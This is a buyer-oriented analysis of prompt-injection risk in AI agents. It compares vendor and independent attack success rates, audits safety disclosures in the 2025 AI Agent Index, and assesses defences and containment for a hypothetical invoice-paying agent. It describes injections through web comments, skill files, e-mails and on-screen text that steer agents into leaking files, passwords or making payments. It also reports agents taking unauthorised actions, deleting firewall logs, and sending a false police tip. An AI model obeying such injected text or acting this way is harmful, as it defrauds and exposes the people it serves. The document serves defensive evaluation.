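Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its results in words, as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. Anthropic also warns that the new model is in some cases more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. The published rates for Opus 5 are therefore a rough, and probably slightly pessimistic, guide to how well Opus 5.5 resists injection.

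The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate browser figure for Opus 5, with no attack succeeding in 129 scenarios. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks in a Major Security Test* (2026) adds that auto mode's safeguards were on, and that the success rate without them was 3.70%. That can't be the share of the 129 scenarios in which an attack succeeded, because 3.70% of 129 isn't a whole number, so it may be a rate per attack.

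Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. The 95% confidence interval includes true attack success rates of up to 2.8%, and applying that limit to a firm's own sites assumes they resemble the ones in the test. The result also applies only to agents with these safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports two sets of results on indirect injection. The first comes from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of its attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks, and an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

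The second set is more informative because it comes from Gray Swan. On 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The figure averages results across coding, computer use and other tools, and OpenAI gives no separate rate for browsers or computer use in its section on prompt injection. Since Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 78.6% between two interfaces, such an average could hide a serious weakness in the interface a firm plans to use.

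Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5 also used Gray Swan's benchmark and allowed 15 attempts, but it used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table shows both comparisons. Newer versions have since replaced nearly every model in it.

| Model | Anthropic's comparison (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's comparison (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
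| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Sol is the only model in both columns of the table, and its rate differs by seven percentage points between them, so the two collections of attacks are evidently not equally hard. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is about four times as safe. It is fairer to compare each model with Sol on the same attacks. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was about a third. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better but doesn't prove it, because the ratios could change with a different mix of attacks.

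The coverage of Gemini 4 Argon doesn't give buyers enough to compare it with Astra or Opus 5. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google describes Argon as its most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection. That compares Argon only with Google's earlier models and gives no attack success rate, number of attempts or browser figure. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 14-page model card and 217-page safety report, calls the model's resistance "world class". But Zvi also complains that he often couldn't tell what the safety report's scores meant, and that Google chose different older models for different comparisons so that Argon always won.

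### Astra's figures for mistakes in a browser

OpenAI does give computer-use and browser figures for a related danger, that of models taking unauthorised actions. It tested its models in realistic office applications, such as e-mail, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted how often they took such actions. Every task could be completed safely.

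OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model should stop and ask. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
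| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Even with a policy telling it when to ask, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of tests, or about one in 23, and the policy did not reduce leaks. Such a policy is therefore not enough for the invoice agent. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rate does not estimate how often Astra would get ordinary payments wrong. The card covers GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's newer browser sample runs GPT-6.2 Astra, which may behave differently.

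### From 49.36% to 1.29%

The most striking improvement on record comes from Anthropic's browser tests. Saban quotes the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reporting that attacks succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5, and describes this as a 38-fold drop in one model generation. For both models, the attacker could try repeatedly in each scenario.

He doesn't say which safeguards were on for either figure. If Anthropic tested both models the same way, the change came from the model's training. If the second figure includes newer safeguards, part of the change came from those. That part could be large, since Anthropic's earlier chart shows that improved safeguards alone cut Sonnet 4.5's rate per attack from 13.8% to 1.9%. A developer who uses Sonnet 4.6 without the safeguards should not count on a rate of 1.29%.

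The 13.8% and 49.36% figures also show how the reported success rate depends on what is counted. Both are for attacks on Sonnet 4.5 in a browser by an attacker with many attempts, but 13.8% is the share of attacks that succeeded, while 49.36% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

Readers can't simply extend the series to the present. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but it assessed this partly with a new benchmark. Benchmarks stop being useful once models pass nearly everything in them, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for that reason. The replacement is usually harder, so a newer model can score worse than its predecessor and still be safer.

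### RedTeamCUA: from a web page to the desktop

Vendors choose their own tests, so independent tests are a useful check. RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues at Ohio State University, connects a virtual desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. Earlier test environments mostly covered either the web or the desktop, so they missed attacks that begin on a web page and do damage on the user's machine.

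The benchmark's 864 cases pair nine ordinary tasks with 24 attack goals, such as sending the user's files to a stranger, altering data or disabling the computer. Each pairing has four versions, which vary how specific the user's request is and whether the attacker writes in plain language or code. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment.

The researchers started most tests with the agent already on the hostile page, so that an agent that got lost on the way would not appear secure. In these tests, attacks succeeded in 42.9% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator and 66.2% against the most vulnerable agent. In complete tasks, where the agent had to find its own way, attacks succeeded in 83% of cases against Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6. Four added defences, including some designed specifically against injection, did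 not protect the agents adequately.

Newer models and products have replaced all of these. The tasks also favour the attacker. The user asks the agent to install software, configure the system or set up a project by following advice it finds online, and the hostile comment appears among genuine instructions for the same job. The agent therefore has to decide which strangers' instructions to follow. The invoice agent needs only facts from the supplier's e-mail, so attacks on it should succeed less often, unless someone asks it to "do what the supplier says".

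### A browser benchmark with no successful thefts

Saban, of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, got what looks like the opposite result. He tested whether attack techniques with reported success rates of 42% to 98% still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded. He built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and wrote 56 attack templates from descriptions in earlier papers.

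No attack succeeded in 140 runs of multi-step tasks. The attacks failed even when the agent's prompt included an instruction to follow any notice it saw on the page, so Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not its prompt.

The study's headline number of 793 runs overstates the evidence for this. Of those runs, 564 were simple one-step tests of the older Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Saban calculates that zero successful attacks in 140 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.60%. That count leaves out the runs on one bank task, because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. With them, attacks succeeded in two of 158 runs, and in both the agent stopped work. In his imitations of the best-known published attacks, GPT-5.4 completed the ordinary task in only 10 of 20 runs, so some of its resistance may again have been incompetence.

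Saban thinks the wording of an attack matters more than the technique, and he doesn't claim that these agents are safe. The most successful earlier attacks used reinforcement learning to find phrases no person would write, whereas his own phrases were close to what models are trained to reject. He tried to test this with a simple automated attacker that added random text and kept whatever worked best. It also failed, in all 100 runs, but it had only five attempts for each combination of task and attack, and the whole experiment cost about $10, far less than a serious attacker could spend.

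His audit of six earlier papers shows why repeating the original attacks can't settle the question. Four had tested a model that is no longer available and had not released the exact text of their best attacks. Withholding the text keeps it from criminals, but it also prevents buyers from checking whether a rate of 98% from last year applies to this year's product.

### The same model in another setting

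Saban then tested the same two models as coding agents, with the attacks in skill files, which are documents with instructions for a particular kind of job. The best method succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The average success rate over all methods was 33.3% against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4. He argues that developers have trained their models hardest against attacks in the browser, and that the resulting resistance doesn't carry over to other settings.

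Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 seem to contradict him, since coding was the safe setting there and the graphical screen the dangerous one, but "coding" described two different channels in these tests. An agent loads a skill file in order to follow it, so a hostile skill file is much harder to recognise than a hostile comment in a program. For a buyer, the channel matters more than the label "coding", and the map of a firm's own attack surface lists the relevant channels.

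Saban found a similar difference among attacks that the agent sees on the screen. He reran 50 cases from VPI-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of visual prompt injection, where the page visibly displays the hostile instructions. With pop-up windows, the newer models tried to do what the attacker wanted in only 1 of 30 runs. When the hostile text was part of the page's normal content, they tried in 5 of 20. Most of those attempts ended at a login page, which might not have appeared if the browser had already been logged in. These samples are small, but the invoice agent would face the second kind of attack, because a supplier's message is normal content on a webmail page.

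### From a test result to a firm's risk

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed once they reach the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the rates for Sol are not the probability of a breach in actual use. To estimate that probability, a firm also needs to know how many attacks to expect.

Suppose the invoice agent receives two hostile e-mails a month. If each succeeds 0.2% of the time, the single-attempt rate against Opus 5, the formula gives a yearly risk of about 5%. At 4.7%, the rate for Opus 4.5, the yearly risk is about 68%. The formula probably overstates both risks, for the reasons above, but it shows how a small difference in single-attempt rates can become a large difference in yearly risk.

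The figure of two e-mails a month is a guess, and no vendor's test can establish the real number. A firm that publishes its invoicing address and pays large bills will attract more attempts than one that doesn't, and a single fraudster could send a year's worth, 24 e-mails, in an afternoon.

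## Comparing what vendors document with what research has shown

An attack success rate is useful to a firm only if it was measured on the product and the kind of work the firm is considering, and most vendors don't publish one. Without that figure, the firm has to rely on documentation, which describes safeguards but often doesn't show how well they work, and on research, which tests defences the product may not include. Comparing the two for each of the agent's powers shows where the firm would be taking the vendor's word.

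### A record for each power

For each thing the agent is supposed to do, the firm can write down six items:

1. The safeguard the vendor documents, with the date of the page.
2. Who enforces it: the trained model, the vendor's service, the developer's program or a person.
3. The vendor's own evidence that it works, with the version and settings tested.
4. Any independent test.
5. The strongest published defence against the same risk.
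6. Whether the vendor says it uses that defence.

A vendor may protect passwords well and files badly, and a single record for the whole product would hide that difference. The fifth item also requires some judgement. For example, a defence that works only on specially labelled websites is a poor standard of comparison for a firm whose bank's website has no such labels.

Other researchers have proposed longer records with a similar purpose. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "capability opacity" for the lack of a structured account of what an agent can access, remember, change, delegate and later prove it did. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agent maturity, includes a test that fits the second item. An agent's policies count as enforced under this test only if a mechanism outside the prompt applies them, such as a gateway that can block a request.

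### Four kinds of gap

The finished record may show one or more of these gaps:

- No safeguard documented. The firm should ask the vendor, and withhold the power until it gets an answer.
- A safeguard without evidence. The vendor describes a protection but publishes no results, so the firm has to test it or assume that it may fail.
- Evidence that does not match the product as sold. The vendor tested another version, another interface or only the underlying model. The firm needs results for the settings it will use.
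- A known defence not adopted. Researchers have published something stronger, and the vendor doesn't say it uses it. The firm may be able to add an equivalent itself, such as payment approval in the bank's own app.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to such a record for the whole market. It documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms for automating office work.

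Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. They divided the work by groups of fields rather than by agent, so that the same person would judge a given feature across all the products. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They used only public information and ran no tests on the agents. They wrote "None found" if they found no public information and "None" if they confirmed that something was absent. A firm should make the same distinction in its own record.

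On 12 December 2025, the team sent the companies draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% of the companies responded, but the team received substantive comments for only 4 of the 30 agents.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, capability benchmarks, rewards for people who report flaws, and known incidents. These eight fields have 240 entries in total, and the researchers found no information for 135 of them.

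| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Developers described safeguards far more often than they published safety results. Of the 30 agents, nine had no documented guardrails, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. At least 16 therefore had a documented guardrail but no published internal safety results. Nine agents had published capability scores, but many of these lacked safety evaluations.

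Disclosure was little better among the most autonomous agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* (copy of 6 July 2026), 13 agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of them disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Even a count of four may be too high. Under the researchers' rules, tests of the underlying model alone should not normally qualify. But the entry for Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, takes its evaluation results from the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues write that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated system card. The count depends on whether a chapter on agents in a model's system card is enough.

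The distinction between a model and an agent matters to a buyer because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer complains that many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little about the safety of the agent built on it. A small company that builds an invoice agent on Claude could cite Anthropic's good figures without having tested its own agent.

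The researchers found no documented sandbox, no third-party testing and no safety evaluation for Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity had published research on a detector called BrowseSafe, but no results for Comet. BrowseSafe was also among the weaker detectors in the later comparison of five, so this research is little reassurance about the browser.

### What an empty field means

A vendor may have a good safeguard and not disclose it. It may have a reason for this, since attackers could use a detailed description of a classifier to practise against it. But that reason doesn't apply to test results, because an attack success rate alone is of little help to attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish these rates without publishing the attacks.

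A completed field can mislead in the other direction, because the average entry is 14 words long and shows only that the vendor has published something on the subject. HubSpot, for example, names a company that carried out a penetration test (an attempt by specialists to break in) but gives neither the method nor the results.

The researchers read sources in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in other languages. They also favoured well-known products from large companies. The University of Cambridge announcement of February 2026 gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350, whereas the paper gives 227. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is the same with either figure.

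The Index's age is a bigger problem. In July 2026 the project's website still presented the 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT Agent and shut down Atlas, two of the 30 products it covers. Claude Cowork was not on the list of candidates, and Chrome's agent could not yet type into pages at the time. The Index is good evidence of how little the industry disclosed at the end of 2025, but a buyer today has to collect the same information again for current products.

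### Three powers of the invoice agent

The table compares what vendors document with what research has shown for three powers in the invoice job, using a different product for each. "None found" means the same as it does in the Index.

| | Logging in: an agent built with Anthropic's computer use tool | File access: Claude Cowork in Auto mode | Payment: Chrome's auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented safeguard | Warning about logged-in use; classifiers scan screenshots | User chooses folders; automated review of actions; permanent deletion needs approval | Confirmation before banking sites and before payment; a second model reviews actions |
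| Who enforces it | Anthropic's service runs the classifiers; the developer protects the password | Anthropic's product, and the user when it asks | Chrome, partly by fixed rules and partly through models |
| Vendor's evidence | Injection rates for Claude models; no separate rate found for stolen passwords | Error rates for the reviewer in coding work | Internal attack tests; no published rates found |
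| Independent test | None found for this set-up | Tests of Claude Code, not Cowork | A test of reading and typing across sites, not of payments |
| Strongest published defence | Hide the password from the model, as SPIDES does | CaMeL's fixed plans and data labels, with specific file tools | CaMeL with a policy on where the account number came from |
| Does the vendor say it uses it? | Not in this set-up | None found; the coding reviewer does work without seeing file contents | In part: Google names CaMeL as an inspiration |
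| Main gap | Known defence not adopted | Evidence does not match the product | Safeguard without evidence |

### Logging in

In its developer documentation (copy of 28 October 2026), Anthropic tells developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data, but for agents that must log in, it suggests putting the username and password in the prompt, inside a labelled tag. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice. Beside the tip, Anthropic warns about logged-in use and refers to a separate guide, which developers should read before they hand over the credentials.

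The advice is reasonable for an empty test account, but following it for the firm's bank account puts the password in the same context as the supplier's e-mail. The tag identifies the text for the model, but it doesn't stop a misled model from typing the password into the wrong page. A stolen password is also worse than a hijacked session, which ends when the bank logs the firm out. The password works until somebody changes it, unless the bank also asks for a second proof of identity.

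The model doesn't need the password to use the account. A developer's program can log in before starting the agent, or fill in the password itself after checking that the page belongs to the bank. OpenAI's cloud browser similarly uses a secure form that the user fills in. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome's agent asks the user before it signs in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

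This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because it sets a developer's toolkit beside finished products. Claude in Chrome works in a browser where the user has already logged in, so nobody has to put a password in the prompt. But a firm that buys an agent from a smaller company should ask how the agent logs in, since the developer may have followed the tip and missed the warning.

What the agent can do once it is inside the account is a separate power and needs its own record.

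### File access

Published descriptions of agents' file access go out of date quickly. In their entry for Claude Code at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that could only read by default. It needed permission to edit a file, run a command or read outside the folder where the user had started it. It could write only in that folder and its subfolders. Users could also turn on a sandbox in which the operating system limited the files and network connections available to the agent's commands.

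Claude Code's auto mode edits files inside the project without asking, and Anthropic has since begun making it the default on most paid plans. A buyer who relied on the Index would expect an approval step that many users no longer see. The folder limit and the approval step also protect against different things. A folder limit that the operating system enforces still holds after an injection has misled the model, but it doesn't protect files inside the folder.

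The firm would more likely use Claude Cowork for office work, but Anthropic's published error rates for automated review come from Claude Code. The independent tests don't cover Cowork either. INFUSE repeated its attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

A folder of invoices is easy to protect with old methods. If the agent can add files but not change existing ones, and the firm keeps a backup, the missing evidence matters much less.

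### Payment and Chrome's security architecture

Google has published one of the most detailed designs for a browser agent on general sale, and it borrows openly from research. Parker, of Chrome's security team, starts from the admission that a model that reads web pages is inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The design therefore puts several checks between the model's proposal and the browser's action:

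1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action.
2. If the action involves a new site, a gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the user's task. The function doesn't see web content.
3. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not the page.
4. After a veto, the planning model tries again. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to the user.
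5. Before a payment, a message or another consequential step, the agent is supposed to ask permission or let the user complete the step.

Some of the other protections are fixed rules. Chrome checks each site against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and requires confirmation before the agent visits a site on the list. Another rule allows the model to write a web address itself only if the address is known and public, because an invented address could carry stolen data. Separately, a classifier examines every page for injections.

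Google says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL and by Willison's dual-LLM pattern, on which CaMeL builds. But CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over to Chrome, because it depends on keeping hostile text away from the planner. Chrome's planner reads that text, and the critic then has to recognise the bad action. Chrome's agent can, however, react to what it finds on the page, which CaMeL's planner can't do.

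Like Anthropic's reviewer, the critic can miss a payment to the right supplier at the wrong account number, because the payment matches the user's stated goal. The stop before payment protects better here, especially if Chrome hands the last step to the bookkeeper, because they then see the bank's own form.

For each task, Google also plans to divide sites into those the agent can only read and those where it can also click and type. This could block many leaks in a shopping task. But in the invoice job, the agent has to send a message from the webmail and type on the bank's site, so the rule would have to let it type on both. The rule would still keep a misled agent away from the firm's other logged-in accounts. A similar rule might have stopped Zenity's WhatsApp attack on Atlas.

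Parker wrote in December 2025 that Google had begun with a simpler form of the design, which tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This may explain why Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another site in the University of Washington's tests a few weeks later, though the full design would keep the model from seeing frames from unrelated sites. Chrome might instead have treated the frame as relevant, because the prompts concerned the test pages themselves. A buyer should still ask which parts of the design are in the current release.

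Google's more recent account doesn't settle this. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the critic, the limits on sites and the stops before financial transactions. It also suggests using the agent to log in to billing platforms and collect PDF invoices, which is close to the first half of the firm's job. Berschadski is more confident than Parker, who wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a sensitive action. He writes that Chrome requires explicit approval, and describes testing meant to make the defences "ironclad".

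Neither post gives an attack success rate, although Google measures it. Parker explains that automated systems generate hostile websites and that engineers use the resulting success rates to judge each change to Chrome. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Both practices make it more likely that the safeguards work, but without published results, a buyer can't tell whether the critic stops 99% of hijacked actions or 70%.

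### Do research defences cost too much?

A vendor could object that the fifth item sets an unfair standard, because a defence that stops every attack by blocking most of the agent's work is useless to customers. The best evidence for this objection is *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday chores such as e-mail and paying bills.

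AgentDyn was built because the usual benchmark, AgentDojo, suits defences that plan ahead. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Every AgentDyn task requires this, and each also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. An agent that ignored all instructions on web pages would fail these tasks. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

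| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2, a classifier | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent, rules for each tool | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, a plan that can change during the task | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
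| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security score is meaningless here. An agent that does nothing would get the same score. DRIFT kept the attack success rate below 1% but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had the best trade-off between usefulness and security. It completed 55% of tasks, though attacks still succeeded 9% of the time.

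These results are a strong argument against demanding CaMeL for a general-purpose assistant, but a much weaker one against demanding it for the invoice agent. Li and colleagues give "pay the bill in this file" as their example of an AgentDojo task that needs no change of plan, because the agent can foresee that it must read the file and then send the money. The firm's task is longer but nearly as predictable, provided the agent has specific tools for mail, files and payments.

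The test also excluded a simple remedy, asking the user. The agents often stopped to do this, so the researchers told them to finish every task without requesting confirmation. The bookkeeper could answer a question when the plan ran out, which would recover some of the lost tasks but take up the bookkeeper's time. The researchers also acknowledge that the attacks were weak by current standards, so the results are more reliable on lost usefulness than on security.

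Defenses also raise running costs, by amounts that vary widely with the design. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use, it used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A related design, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step. Zverev and colleagues estimate that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, depending on the model, and $0.17 to $0.66 without it. If the invoice job costs about the same, processing 20 invoices a week with SPIDES would cost about $7 to $28, which is very little compared with the loss from one fraudulent payment.

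An agent with a defence can use fewer tokens than one without. *CapLite* (2026) presents a design for small language models that used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL. No attack succeeded against this design, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL. Agents using either defence completed about 29% of tasks under attack. With three looser defences, they completed 35% to 41%, but between 214 and 676 attacks succeeded. A firm that moves money may not want to accept weaker security in order to complete more tasks.

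Better engineering probably won't remove the trade-off between security and usefulness. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects how much usefulness is lost when data is tracked and restricted. Some arrangements preserved more usefulness than others, but there was a limit to how much design alone could recover. The study suggests that the next step is better rules for when protected data may be released. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a broad survey, also concludes that practical, general-purpose defences "remain largely elusive".

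Buyers can therefore reasonably ask whether a vendor uses a research defence, but a "no" is not always negligence. A vendor of a general browser agent has good reason not to set every step in advance. It has much less reason to show the model a password, or to let an agent on a narrow payment job take the account number from an e-mail, because preventing either has few drawbacks. A vendor that rejects a defence because it breaks too many tasks can say so and publish the measurement.

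The objection also applies to only one of the four gaps. A vendor can document a safeguard, publish its test results and repeat the tests on the version it sells without making the agent less useful.

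## Containing an agent and testing it before use

A firm can limit what an agent can reach even if the vendor has adopted none of the research defences. These limits still work after a hostile e-mail has misled the model, and they reduce the damage from the agent's own mistakes. Six national agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend this approach in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment before efficiency.

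They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out paying bills from a live bank account. A firm that followed this advice strictly would let the agent collect invoices at most and leave payments to the bookkeeper. A firm that still wants the agent to pay bills should set the following limits before the first job.

### Separate accounts

The agent should have its own accounts instead of using the bookkeeper's. If the bank offers this option, the agent's bank login could allow it to prepare payments but not release them.

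The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to e-mail, contracts and financial systems. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work. The agencies recommend narrow permissions, credentials that expire when the job ends, and a fresh check at each request.

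The US standards institute NIST gave similar advice on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants each agent to have an identity distinct from the people it works for, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's login, nobody can tell from the bank's records which of them made a payment. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, but a small firm can already give its agent a separate user account.

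### A disposable sandbox

OpenAI gives developers specific isolation settings in its integration guide (copy of 23 November 2026). Several come from sample programs that use Docker, software that runs programs in containers on a computer called the host.

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent's desktop is on an internal-only network | Programs on the desktop can't contact outside sites or send data to them |
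| The container has no host files | A misled agent can't read or change the bookkeeper's documents |
| The container has no host credentials and no access to Docker's control connection | The agent can't use the host's logins or start another container with wider access |
| The browser starts with no environment variables, the settings that one program passes to another | The browser doesn't inherit passwords and keys that developers often store there |
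| Extensions and local file access are off, where possible | A malicious extension can't steer the agent, and the browser can't open local files |
| Generated code runs in a separate service from the API client, the program that communicates with OpenAI | A script can't read the client's secret key or tamper with its approval checks |
| The container's files disappear when it stops | Malicious software from one job can't wait there for the next |

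Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects only the host's credentials. Once the invoice agent logs in to the bank, the bank's cookie is inside the sandbox, where malicious software from an attachment might copy it. The firm can reduce this risk by opening attachments in one sandbox and the bank's website in another.

Open sessions and saved files can also remain after the job ends. In OpenAI's desktop sample, the desktop stays open after the agent's program ends so that a developer can inspect the result. In another sample, screenshots saved on the host remain after the container is removed. For the invoice agent, those screenshots could show bank balances and suppliers' account numbers, so someone has to delete them.

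### Outbound traffic

An internal-only network suits an exercise with a text editor, but the invoice agent needs access to the webmail and the bank. For internet tasks, OpenAI recommends a virtual machine or another environment that permits access only to the sites the task requires.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give the same advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should use a strict allow list and send all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.

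If the list contains only the webmail and the bank, the agent can't open a fake bank page, download software from a stranger's site or upload records to an attacker's server. But the list doesn't control what the agent does on a permitted site. The agent can still e-mail the firm's records to a stranger through the webmail, and the attacker may even have a mailbox with the same provider. The firm therefore has to restrict recipients in the mail service.

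### Time and step limits

OpenAI's sample client waits 30 seconds for a script to return a result. OpenAI warns that the script may keep running after the client stops waiting. If the bank's page is slow, the model could treat a payment as failed and submit it again while the original script is still finishing. To prevent this, the developer should enforce the deadline in the environment that runs the script. After any interruption, the program should check the bank's list of recent payments before letting the model try again.

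A cap on the number of steps stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but not a quick theft, because forwarding an e-mail takes only a few steps. For the invoice agent, it is more useful to limit the harm it can do. The bank can cap the payment amount, and the developer's program can allow only one payment and one outgoing e-mail per job.

### Logs and a way to stop

The developer's program should record each action, the page where it happened and who approved it, and the agent should not be able to edit the record. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the disk. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend isolating agents from the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

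The bank and the mail provider also keep their own records, which are better evidence than the agent's account of what it did. The firm should keep its copies for months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

Closing the agent's program may not be enough to stop a run. Someone should also shut down the sandbox and revoke the agent's access at the bank and the mail provider, in case a session is still open elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to have shutdown policies for when monitoring fails, so the invoice agent should stop if logging stops working.

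### Paying the wrong invoice

An agent can pay a fraudster even when all these limits work, because containment blocks actions outside the agent's job and making payments is part of that job. The bank can be on the allow list and the amount below the cap, while the log accurately records a transfer to the wrong account.

If the bank allows it, the firm can narrow this gap by having the bank restrict payments to a list of approved accounts that the agent can't change. Even then, the agent could pay a real supplier's bill twice or pay for goods that never arrived, so someone still has to compare each invoice with the firm's orders and earlier payments.

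### Data the agent can reach but shouldn't use

An agent can also leak data without leaving its permitted sites or receiving a hostile instruction. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when a web form requests something the user hasn't supplied. For example, a user gives the agent the details for returning a product, but the shop's form also requires an order number. The agent can leave the field blank, ask the user or search the user's account. While searching, it may pick up payment details and the names of family members. The form then suggests that extra information would help, and the agent includes some of what it found.

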